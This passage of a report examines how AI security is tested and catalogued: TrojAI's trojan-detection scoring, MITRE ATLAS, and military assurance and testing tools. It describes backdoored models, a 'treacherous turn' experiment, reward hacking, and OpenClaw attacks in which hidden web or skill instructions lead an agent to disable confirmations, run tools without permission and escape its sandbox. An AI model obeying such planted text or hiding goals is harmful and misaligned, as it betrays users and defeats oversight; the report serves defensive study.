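A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, which created another way to cheat, even by accident. By making small changes and keeping those that raised its score, a team could gradually fit its detector to the test set without seeing it. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020), its test team listed holdout scores for the five containers that had passed the first round. Three of them, from two teams, passed again. The test team concluded that entrants as a group had not overfitted. This reading was reasonable but generous, since the other two containers failed. But with only 100 holdout models, each score was so uncertain that those two failures could have been bad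 luck.

### Scoring the detectors

The first main score was cross-entropy, which measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth. If a detector gives probability *p* that a model has a trojan, its penalty is −ln(*p*) when the model does have one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The pass mark in Round 1 was half that, 0.3465.

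The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a 0.9 probability of having a trojan gets a penalty of 2.30, and one that gives it 0.99 gets 4.61. At 1.0 the penalty is infinite unless the scoring software caps it. Yet all three results would lead the agency to the same wrong conclusion, that the model has a trojan.

In a hypothetical example, three detectors each examine the same five trojaned and five clean models. All three flag every trojaned model and wrongly flag the same clean one, so each classifies nine of the ten models correctly. The detectors differ only in their confidence.

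| Probability for flagged models | Probability for cleared models | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | ROC-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.921 | 0.90 |

The first detector would have passed Round 1, but the second would have failed. The third does worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

ROC-AUC is the same for all three detectors because it depends only on how each one ranks the models. It is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher number than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Of the 25 possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, each detector ranks 20 correctly and ties on the five that include the wrongly flagged model, which gives 22.5 out of 25, or 0.90.

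The real scores show a milder version of the same effect. On the Round 1 holdout set, entries from the teams Perspecta and trojaicy had similar ROC-AUCs, 0.920 and 0.895. But their cross-entropies were 0.281 and 0.399, and only Perspecta's was low enough to pass.

Performers learned to cap their probabilities to avoid the worst penalties, and they spent a lot of time on such adjustments. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main score so that teams would concentrate on telling trojaned models from clean ones. (In their conclusions, Reese and colleagues describe this less sharply, as a shift to using both measures.)

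The change to ROC-AUC was sensible for a research contest, but it lost information that an agency needs. An official with one suspicious model has nothing to rank it against and must decide whether to use it. ROC-AUC doesn't show where to set the threshold for that decision, or whether a reported probability of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the model contains a trojan. NIST did send each team its error rates at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so a team could work out where to set the threshold for the test set.

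### Scoring the repairs

In the two mitigation rounds, teams received models and tried to remove any trojans. NIST then ran the repaired models on both ordinary and triggered inputs. A repair can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by damaging the model, and the program combined the two in a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

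Suppose a repair reduces the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.57. The repair has removed 80% of the trojan's effect and kept 95% of the accuracy, so Fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. For large language models, the program used the MMLU score in place of accuracy. For clean models, which have no trojan to remove, it set the first factor to 1, so any lost accuracy lowered the score.

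Multiplying the two parts stops a team from winning by ruining the model. In the language-model round, one entry from SRI's team left an average attack success rate of 0.405, the lowest on the leaderboard. But its repaired models averaged 0.251 on MMLU, about the score expected from random guessing, and its Fidelity was 0.298, the second lowest of seven.

A single number can also hide a choice that the user ought to make. A repair that removed 95% of the trojan's effect but kept only 80% of the accuracy would score 0.76 too. An agency that feared sabotage might prefer it to the repair in the first example, which leaves a trigger that still works about one time in five, so an attacker who can try repeatedly would soon succeed. Reese and colleagues let the user decide how much of each kind of failure is acceptable.

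### What the design could not test

The program's most obvious limit was model size. Reese and colleagues report that the largest models had up to 9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, but elsewhere they list models above 7 billion as a gap in coverage. Either way, the program did not test models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, which were already in use before it ended. It also left out speech models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents built on language models.

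The test sets got smaller as the models got larger. The April 2024 language-model round had only 12 test models. If half of them had trojans, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and ranking one pair wrongly would lower the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. A perfect score on that round is therefore much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 288 image classifiers.

The evaluators could test only for triggers they had thought of. Their text triggers were particular words or phrases, and no round used a text equivalent of the photo filter, such as a change in the style of a whole passage. Keltin Grimes of the Software Engineering Institute and colleagues have shown that a trojan can also respond to a topic, such as computer science, with no fixed wording. The T&E teams also excluded trojans hidden in a network's structure rather than its weights, because a buyer can compare the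 structure with published designs. The entrance test for models removed most weak trojans, although a weak trojan might be enough for a saboteur with many chances to use its trigger.

Scores from one round may not hold for other models. NIST's *Results* page cautions that they apply only to the dataset used and don't measure a detector's general quality.

The half-and-half mix of clean and trojaned models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of the models it flags in a TrojAI test set will have trojans. If only one model in 1,000 had a trojan, the same detector would flag about 100 clean models for each trojaned one. Its ROC-AUC would be identical in both cases, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common trojans are. An agency would need either a much lower false alarm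 rate or some other reason to suspect a particular model.

The T&E teams also studied bad behavior that nobody had planted. They probed clean models for "natural" trojans, and in a separate experiment they tried to produce a "treacherous turn," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that hides an unwanted goal until people can no longer stop it. The evaluation team trained agents in simple simulated environments where the rewards favored such a turn, with a signal or another agent standing in for the human observer. The team could easily plant the behavior by poisoning the data or having the agent imitate examples, but no agent developed it through ordinary training. This result is weak evidence about larger systems, which can represent far more about their situation than these agents could.

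Even if such behavior had appeared in the test models, a detector could not have earned credit for finding it. The evaluators labeled every model they had not sabotaged as clean, so flagging one for a dangerous flaw it had learned by itself would have counted as a false alarm on the leaderboard.

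## How MITRE ATLAS records attacks on AI systems

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a free public catalog of the ways attackers target AI systems. It collects attacks that others have carried out or demonstrated, unlike TrojAI, whose testers planted their own trojans and so knew what each model contained. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks, which gives security teams a common vocabulary for describing break-ins.

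### What the catalog contains

ATLAS is organized as a table in which each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. The cells below each tactic are techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. MITRE also lists mitigations, which are countermeasures, and case studies, which describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques.

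MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, lists 16 tactics in its 2026.07 release. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its full internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training a copy of it to practice on.

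ATLAS splits a trojan attack into two steps. The attacker plants the trojan with Poison AI Model and sets it off with Insert Backdoor Trigger. ATLAS also has an entry for altering a model's architecture, which TrojAI's testers left out of their rounds. These entries explain how an attack works and how it connects to others, but an agency can't use them to find out whether a model it just bought contains a trojan, which was the purpose of TrojAI's detectors.

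Many ATLAS entries have little to do with AI. People who attack AI systems also register web domains, open accounts and send phishing emails. MITRE tags these steps "Enterprise" to separate them from attacks on predictive, generative or agentic AI.

MITRE (2023) recommends the catalog for threat assessments and for red teaming inside a company. That year the ATLAS team also released add-ons for Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attacks, to let security teams try some of the techniques on their own systems.

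### Origin and growth

MITRE and Microsoft released the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Eleven other organizations contributed, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus, the University of Toronto and one FFRDC, the Software Engineering Institute. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) says the company took part because over four years it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems.

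In an interview MITRE published about the launch, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its AI and autonomy center, compared AI to the internet of the late 1980s, when engineers were trying to make it work and weren't building in security. He wanted the matrix to draw on real incidents because anyone who tried to imagine every possible weakness would "never get anywhere." But his colleague Charles Clancy, who repeated an old power industry joke that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries, thought people often overstated the risks of AI.

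The project became ATLAS in 2021. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* quotes MITRE executives who by then were presenting the project as part of a technology competition between nations.

| Release | Techniques | Including sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 112 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 170 | roughly 50 or more |

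The figures for the first two releases come from MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). For May 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* counted 101 techniques in MITRE's data file, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives the approximate total including sub-techniques. The last case-study count is estimated from MITRE's numbering, which had reached 51 by February 2026.

ATLAS has grown in bursts. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 two months earlier. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security company Zenity, nearly all of them about agents.

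The counts are a poor guide to how fast attacks are increasing. MITRE can split one technique into several, and it imported some of the original ones from ATT&CK. The division between the two catalogs is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October release of ATT&CK that added AI-focused techniques, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

### From a report to an entry

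Anyone can propose an addition to ATLAS by writing to its team or uploading a case study through its website, and a company can also join the MITRE center that helps develop the catalog. The website checks each uploaded case study against a fixed template, according to MITRE's technical instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. This check catches missing or badly formatted fields but not false claims, so someone at MITRE still has to judge whether the attack happened as described.

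MITRE's standard of evidence is broad. It accepts attacks seen in the real world and also realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Until September 2025 the data file did not grade techniques by how strong their evidence was. MITRE then added a maturity label with three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
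- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

The 2026.07 release of ATLAS lists determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data as Feasible, inserting a backdoor trigger as Demonstrated, and poisoning training data as Realized.

MITRE gives deepfake-assisted phishing its lowest label, Feasible, although the entry describes criminals who impersonated executives and caused large losses, and cites a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. This may be because the label Realized requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, while these criminals used AI to deceive people. But a security team that filtered the table for attacks already happening would miss this one.

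MITRE clears the material before publishing it. The September 2025 release notes and MITRE's post on OpenClaw both carry a public release approval, but neither names a federal office or contract. ATLAS releases used to be irregular, with three in 2024, but *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to a monthly schedule.

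Some victims will not want their case in a public catalog. In October 2024 MITRE opened a separate channel, AI Incident Sharing, for "attacks or accidents" that involve AI systems in use. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for a trusted group whose members receive anonymized data about other incidents (MITRE, 2024). MITRE runs a similar database for sharing information about aviation safety hazards. SecurityWeek reported that AI Incident Sharing is modeled on traditional intelligence sharing and uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging data about cyberattacks.

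Limiting access to member organizations probably brings in reports that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. It also means that independent researchers outside those organizations see only the public case studies and miss some of the best evidence about AI failures.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. In early 2026, security researchers reported a series of serious weaknesses in it. MITRE (2026) investigated four of these incidents and published its findings on February 9, six days after the last one.

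In the earliest case, from January 25, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The agent's configuration file held credentials for the services it was connected to, and the researcher could take over its working environment by typing requests into the chat window.

The next day's case was a proof of concept involving a "skill," an add-on that gives the agent a new ability. Researchers hid a malicious instruction in a skill, shared the skill on a public registry, and exploited software flaws to make it look trustworthy. It recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

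The third case shows most clearly how MITRE turns an incident into a chain. A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's whole computer. In the terms of the ATLAS table, the attack had at least three steps:

1. The user opens the link (technique: Malicious Link; tactic: Execution).
2. The web page changes the agent's settings so that it no longer asks the user to confirm its actions (technique: Modify AI Agent Configuration; tactic: Defense Evasion).
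3. The agent runs commands outside the isolated environment that was supposed to contain it (technique: Escape to Host; tactic: Privilege Escalation).

The flaw also has an entry in CVE, MITRE's catalog of software vulnerabilities. A CVE entry identifies a flaw in particular versions of one product, so it is useful until users install a fixed version. The ATLAS techniques describe a pattern that could recur in another company's agent. For example, the general entry for Malicious Link now includes a warning about agents that accept connections without checking which website they come from.

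MITRE's February report listed the mitigation for all three of these steps as "Still Under Investigation." A defender could learn how the attack worked but would find no ATLAS countermeasure for any stage. This was partly because MITRE published the report within a week.

The fourth case came from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. Its researchers put hidden instructions in a web page. When the agent read the page, it treated them as legitimate commands, ran a tool without permission and stored further instructions that would affect its later sessions. The attacker could then keep sending it commands from a remote server. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the model will read it instead of prompting the model directly.

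MITRE drew the four cases as a single graph to see which techniques they shared. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up repeatedly. Sundar calls these "chokepoint" techniques. A defense against one of them could stop several attacks that otherwise look different.

The OpenClaw agent stored everything in the same memory, without recording whether it came from the user, a web page or a stranger's add-on. The same agent both read untrusted material and held powerful permissions, and it could delete files or send data out without approval. MITRE recommended separating these functions, limiting permissions and having a person approve risky actions. It concluded that the worst attacks on such systems may abuse their intended features rather than exploit low-level bugs.

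The claims about novelty and likelihood are weaker. MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw," but also said all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere. Its table of "unique" techniques includes several that ATLAS had listed since September 2025, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration. MITRE also suggested using the graph to judge which vulnerabilities are most likely to matter, but security researchers produced all four cases, so the graph mostly reflects what they chose to try in those ten days.

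### Who pays for ATLAS

Much of the recent growth of ATLAS came through a project called Secure AI, which began in June 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as a joint effort between ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center describes itself as a nonprofit, privately funded research organization that MITRE operates. It is not an FFRDC.

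The money comes from member companies. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get Involved* page, participants pay dues and fund individual research projects, and other benefactors make donations. Its *Secure AI* page has a section for "Funding Research Participants." Sundar (2025) wrote that 16 members supported the project's first phase. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations for the second phase, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Siemens, Verizon Business and the hospital company HCA Healthcare.

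That second phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. By these figures, much of the present catalog dates from when banks, security vendors and other companies were paying for its development.

ATLAS is therefore not a defense product in the sense that TrojAI was. No military or intelligence agency appears in the published accounts as the sponsor of Secure AI, whose members paid for work that they wanted everyone to be able to use. The public documents do not establish private funding for all of ATLAS, however. The funding of its earlier years is less clear, and MITRE's staff may also have worked on it with internal or government money. In 2023, the team began advising a NATO group on threats to AI systems.

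Private funding avoids a sponsor's power to withhold results, but it brings back the conflict of interest that FFRDCs exist to prevent. HiddenLayer, a first-phase collaborator, supplied one of the OpenClaw cases, and Zenity helped write the entries on agents. Both companies benefit if buyers worry about such attacks. Their entries can still be correct, and the people who find attacks on AI agents will often work for companies that sell protection against them. Clancy said in 2020 that organizations needed a neutral party to combine their reports and protect their privacy, and that MITRE could be that party. This is reasonable because MITRE has no competing security product to sell, but the members still influence which subjects get attention.

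Microsoft is the only leading developer of AI models to appear on both lists of collaborators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither.

### Frequency, severity and groups of agents

Security teams can't use ATLAS to determine which attack to worry about most, because its maturity labels don't measure how often an attack occurs or how much damage it does. One confirmed incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and more incidents don't change the label. MITRE cites a case in which criminals defeated a tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million, but a trivial real attack would earn a technique the same label.

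MITRE has partly addressed this. The website now lets users filter techniques by maturity, and the incident-sharing scheme could eventually supply data on frequency, at least to its members. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes a more direct solution for ATT&CK, a project to rank its techniques by how often they appear in public threat reports and how readily defenders can act on them. The plans for ATLAS in the same document are instead to find the data sources that would reveal each attack, build testing tools and study criminals' use of AI.

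Attacks on groups of agents that work together are also awkward to describe in ATLAS. All four OpenClaw cases involved a single agent and an outside attacker. If an attacker compromised one agent, which then passed bad instructions to several others, ATLAS could record each transfer as an indirect prompt injection. But a list of techniques doesn't show how far the problem could spread, which is what the defender would most want to know.

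Later additions help somewhat. In October 2025 MITRE added a tactic for lateral movement, or spreading from one part of a system to another, and noted that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. An entry from March 2026 covers attacks that trap an agent in a loop of delegating work to itself. Sundar planned to add ATLAS to Attack Flow, a tool for diagramming how one step of an attack leads to the next.

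### Misbehavior without an attacker

The most important limit of ATLAS for alignment research is that its table has no natural place for a model that learned a harmful goal in training and acts on it without outside help. ATLAS defines a technique as a way of pursuing a tactic, and the description of each of the 16 tactics begins with the words "The adversary is."

Alignment appears in ATLAS mostly as a defense that attackers try to break. The entry on jailbreaks describes how attackers get a model to override its "safety/alignment behaviors." Another entry covers attackers who remove those behaviors from a model, and cites a paper on the internal mechanism behind models' refusals. ATLAS also covers ordinary model errors that attackers can exploit. For example, language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and an attacker can publish malicious software under one of those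 names.

The OpenClaw report comes closer to the alignment problem. It notes, among other weaknesses, that the agent relies on an outside language model without checking that model's fine-tuning data or "safety alignment." MITRE classifies this as supply chain compromise, and the only mitigation it gives is to control access to stored models and data. That could keep a saboteur out, but it would do nothing about a fault the developer had accidentally trained into the model.

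An analyst could instead treat the misbehaving model as the adversary. If an agent turned off its own safeguards, left its isolated environment and copied data elsewhere, ATLAS would have a name for each step. An insider may be an even better comparison, since the agent would be misusing access that its owner had given it. MITRE's center has a separate catalog of insider threats, but built it around human employees.

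Some of the countermeasures would work whether a hidden web page or the model's own training led the agent to propose a harmful action. These include requiring a person to approve every deletion, limiting the agent's permissions, and logging its activity. Filters for malicious text would not help if the cause were training, because there would be no such text to find.

The incident-sharing scheme is the most likely place for a company to report damage that its agent caused without outside interference, because the scheme accepts accidents as well as attacks. The trusted group could then learn from the case. Turning it into a public ATLAS entry would be harder, because the description would have to include an adversary.

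## How the centers test AI systems that the military buys

TrojAI's detectors looked for one kind of sabotage, and ATLAS lists ways to attack an AI system. An official buying such a system must decide more broadly whether it will work well and safely enough to use. These decisions are now common. Defense Department offices reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review whose examples include automatic target recognition and AI agents.

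The research centers write procedures, build test software and analyze results, while government officials decide what to buy and field. The centers support developmental testing and the operational testing that follows, which uses the system in realistic missions.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing more finely for AI. Its slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), describe separate tests for the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who work with it, and the whole system on a mission against realistic adversaries. A model that passes the first test can still fail the last, for example because its users ignore it.

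### The 2025 assurance framework

Before testing anything, a program has to decide what it needs to know. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a procedure for this. Five of the seven authors worked at CDAO, one at MITRE and one at APL. The framework shares many concepts with a process MITRE published in 2024 for a wider range of organizations, but adds military terms and the approvals a defense system needs before it can be used.

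The basic unit is the assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular claim about the system is true. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks," from design to disposal. Developers then break this claim into narrower ones that they can test.

The procedure has three phases:

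1. **Prepare for assurance.** The developers describe the mission, the system, its users and any misuse they can foresee. They write the claims and choose what evidence would support each one and how reviewers will judge it. All of this goes into an assurance plan.
2. **Establish assurance.** The developers test the system, fix what they find and test again. They repeat this until the people named in the plan accept the case for the top-level claim.
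3. **Maintain assurance.** After the system enters service, its operators watch for accidents and changes in performance. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues give no worked example, so the one below is hypothetical. A program wants to buy a model that marks aircraft in satellite photographs of airfields, for human analysts to check.

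| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible decision if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 90% of aircraft in clear daylight | Test on labeled images of airfields that were not in the training data | Collect more training images and retest |
| It still finds 80% in haze or with a noisy sensor | The same images with simulated haze and noise | Restrict the model to clear images |
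| Printed patterns can't make it miss or invent aircraft | Photographs of patterns designed to fool it | Require a second source before acting on a detection |
| Analysts notice most of its mistakes | A trial with working analysts and a normal workload | Change the display or the training |
| Its accuracy lasts when a new satellite enters service | Monitoring and a fresh test on the new images | Stop using it on that satellite's images |

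The second row shows how much the top-level claim depends on the words "defined scope." If the model fails in haze, the developers can improve it or declare hazy images out of scope, and either would make the claim true. The second option takes less work, but it protects people only if analysts know about the restriction and follow it even when they are busy.

A single shared argument is useful mainly because it can expose gaps between specialists' reviews. The paper describes a robot that passes two separate reviews. A cybersecurity team looks for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. Separate reviews also waste time, since developers may have to rerun tests or rewrite the same report for several offices.

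The framework sets no minimum performance or maximum risk, and it lets each organization choose its test methods and assign roles. This flexibility makes sense because a system that selects targets needs very different standards from one that sorts invoices, but it also means that a strict office and a lenient one could both complete every step. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so the label depends partly on how easily those people are satisfied.

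Hidden behavior is especially hard to fit into such a case. The framework uses a military safety standard's definition of risk, which combines an accident's severity with its likelihood. If a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger that no test includes, the developers have no basis for estimating that likelihood. Kapusta and colleagues list poisoned training data as a threat and call for red teaming, but they do not say how much searching would be enough. The same difficulty applies to a harmful goal that the model learned by itself.

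An agency could get evidence for claims like these from MITRE's assurance laboratory. According to MITRE's *AI Assurance* page, the laboratory's tools include ATLAS and Dioptra, a software platform for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is.

### The guidebook for developmental testers

In February 2025, the Department of Defense's developmental testing office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* for government test teams. MITRE's Pomales and Charnetzki prepared their checklist-based score for the same office.

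The guidebook starts from the position that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. The outputs are unpredictable, and a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Models have too many parameters to examine individually, and those parameters usually have no obvious meaning. A model's behavior also depends in complicated ways on its training data. Developers change their systems so often that test results from a month ago may not apply to the current version.

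Its main advice is to involve testers much earlier. Traditionally, a test team might receive a nearly finished system and a list of requirements. With machine learning, the team should help write the requirements, because some can't be tested. For the hypothetical detector, "finds 90% of aircraft longer than 10 meters in clear daylight" is a much better requirement than "detects aircraft reliably," provided that someone can afford to collect and label enough images to check it.

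Testers should also help work out how soldiers will use the system. A detector that misses one aircraft in 10 may be good enough to direct an analyst's attention but useless for an official count.

CDAO drew similar lessons from supporting real programs. It warns in its slides that a program's first choice of performance measures will be wrong. It also warns that testers "will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when they divide the data between training and testing, so they should keep some in reserve, as NIST did with TrojAI's holdout models.

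The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI is a set of human-written rules, since ordinary software testing covers those. The omission of generative AI is more serious, because generative models were already in wide use by February 2025 and GAO's examples of current military uses include agents. The first edition mostly leaves generative AI to later releases, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense (2026) has since published a companion guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

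A new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* (2026) from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for purchasing staff. The guidebook's advice to make requirements testable still applies, but testers may have to give it to different people at a different point.

### Lincoln Laboratory's testing software

CDAO surveyed military programs and found that each was building its own test resources but hoped for shared ones. It responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries for testing AI models. JATIC is partly meant to let testers without a background in AI get 80% to 90% of the way to a good test.

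Lincoln Laboratory contributed MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), open-source software that lets the other tools work together. CDAO's list of JATIC tools includes a "jatic toolbox" developed by MIT, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog* (2025) records that the toolbox became MAITE in December 2023. The laboratory published it on the Python Package Index that month.

Most of the other developers on CDAO's list are companies, including IBM, Kitware, MORSE Corp and Two Six Technologies. Their tools would ordinarily use data in different formats, so a tester would have to write new code to connect each tool to each model. MAITE specifies a standard form for the main parts of a test, so a tester can convert the model and the data once and then use them with any compatible tool. Similarly, NIST used a standard container in TrojAI to run every team's detector in the same way.

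A tutorial, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024), goes through a complete test. Four things go in:

- **A dataset:** four everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection, with the correct box and label for each object.
- **A model:** a public object detector that its developers trained on COCO.
- **A metric:** mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors.
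- **An augmentation:** random noise, which makes the photographs grainy.

The software runs the detector on the original photographs and calculates the score, then adds the noise and repeats the test. The score falls 37%, from 0.3713 to 0.2338.

To understand that number, it helps to see how the metric works. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the metric compares this with the true box:

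Overlap = area inside both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

In the tutorial, a box is correct if it has the right label and the overlap is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. A detector can usually raise its recall by drawing more boxes, but more of them will then be wrong. Average precision summarizes this trade-off by averaging the best precision the detector achieves at or above each of 11 levels of recall (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1).

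Suppose a photograph contains four aircraft, and the detector draws four boxes. The two boxes in which it has the most confidence are correct, the third contains a fuel truck, and the fourth is correct. The detector misses the last aircraft. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, which covers six of the 11 levels. It is 0.75 at the next two levels. The detector never reaches the top three, so each of those counts as zero:

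Average precision = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0) / 11 = 0.68

When there are several types of object, the metric calculates a score for each type and takes the mean.

The tutorial's scores are a poor measure of how good the detector is. They come from only four photographs, which is far too few, to keep the download small. The tutorial also discards any box to which the detector gives a confidence score below 0.9, which probably lowers the detector's recall even on clean photographs. Comparing the two runs is still useful because only the noise changed between them.

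Other JATIC tools are used before and after such a test. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes DataEval, a package that checks a dataset for duplicates, outliers and misleading patterns. For example, if every training image of a bomber showed snow, the model might learn to recognize snow instead of the bomber. DataEval can also compare the training data with images from actual operations, and estimate the error that even an ideal model would make. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) produces more realistic disturbances than random noise, and a third tool highlights which parts of an image influenced the model's answer.

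The tools work together to some extent. Kitware developed NRTK, but NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* uses MAITE to run an object detector on altered images, much as Lincoln Laboratory's tutorial does.

DataEval's documentation describes the final product of a formal test as a report with findings and recommendations, written by an engineer independent of the model's developers, so the program manager doesn't have to read any code. One JATIC tool, Gradient, turns test results into PowerPoint slides. For the aircraft detector, a good report would give the scores on clear and hazy images, show typical mistakes, and recommend whether to restrict the model's use. It should also report precision and recall separately, because a program manager worried about missed aircraft can't tell from a score of 0.68 whether the model missed aircraft or mistook fuel trucks for them.

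JATIC's scope was narrow. According to CDAO's 2024 slides, it tested only models, not whole systems, and started with image classification and object detection. The same slides list "gamification and reward hacking" among the features of AI that make testing harder. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is also a central concern of alignment research, and adding noise to photographs would not reveal it.

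### Deliberate attacks on object detectors

Random noise is also a much easier test than a deliberate attack. Attackers can print a pattern calculated to confuse a particular model and place it where a camera will see it. In 2019 a MITRE team led by A. Braunegg tested how well this works outdoors while building a dataset called *APRICOT*. The team printed patches designed to make three object detectors, all trained on the COCO image dataset, report things that weren't there. The researchers photographed the patches in public places at different distances and angles and in different light, producing more than 1,000 labeled photographs.

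The attack was much less reliable under real conditions than in edited digital images. But some patches still made a detector report the false object that the attackers had chosen, and a few fooled detectors they weren't designed for. The researchers also had some success defending against the attack with software that could often flag a patch as an anomaly, even if it hadn't encountered that type before.

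Two Six's Armory, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, later included photographs from MITRE's APRICOT, and CDAO lists Armory among the JATIC tools. A program testing an aircraft detector could therefore use software that draws on MITRE's work. The program would still need new patches and photographs, because APRICOT shows everyday street scenes, which look very different from satellite images of airfields.

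### Whether people can check a specification

The 2025 guidebook recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system obeys certain rules. For example, engineers might write a rule that a robot must never enter a restricted area and must reach its destination within 10 minutes, and then prove that its plan follows the rule. Engineers then don't have to test every possible situation. But the proof covers only the rule as written, so a person still has to judge whether the rule captures what the mission requires.

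A Lincoln Laboratory experiment suggests that people are bad at judging whether a robot that follows a given set of rules will always stay safe and complete its task. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a simple grid. The rules appeared as logical formulas, as text closer to ordinary English or as decision trees.

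Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on flawed ones. Approving a flawed set is the more dangerous error, because the purpose of a safety check is to catch flaws. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Overall, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

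The setting was artificial. A real review team would have more time, colleagues to consult and software that searches for counterexamples, but military missions are also much more complicated than capture the flag on a grid. The experiment weakens the common argument that a formal specification makes a system easy for people to check, though it doesn't undermine the proofs themselves. A program that uses formal methods should test its reviewers too, perhaps by slipping in some specifications known to be wrong.

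The result also bears on the fourth claim in the hypothetical assurance case, that analysts will notice the model's mistakes. Many safety plans rely on a person to catch what the software misses, though few programs would rely on a sensor that way without measuring how well it performs.

### Operational testing after the 2025 cuts

Operational testing is the last major check before the military uses a weapon widely. The military services run most of these tests, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, and had it report directly to both the defense secretary and Congress.

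DOT&E depends heavily on the Systems and Analyses Center, an FFRDC at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which supplies analysts and manages the raw test data that the office uses. An action officer, the DOT&E employee who follows a particular weapon, needs this data to check whether the tests support the program's claims about it.

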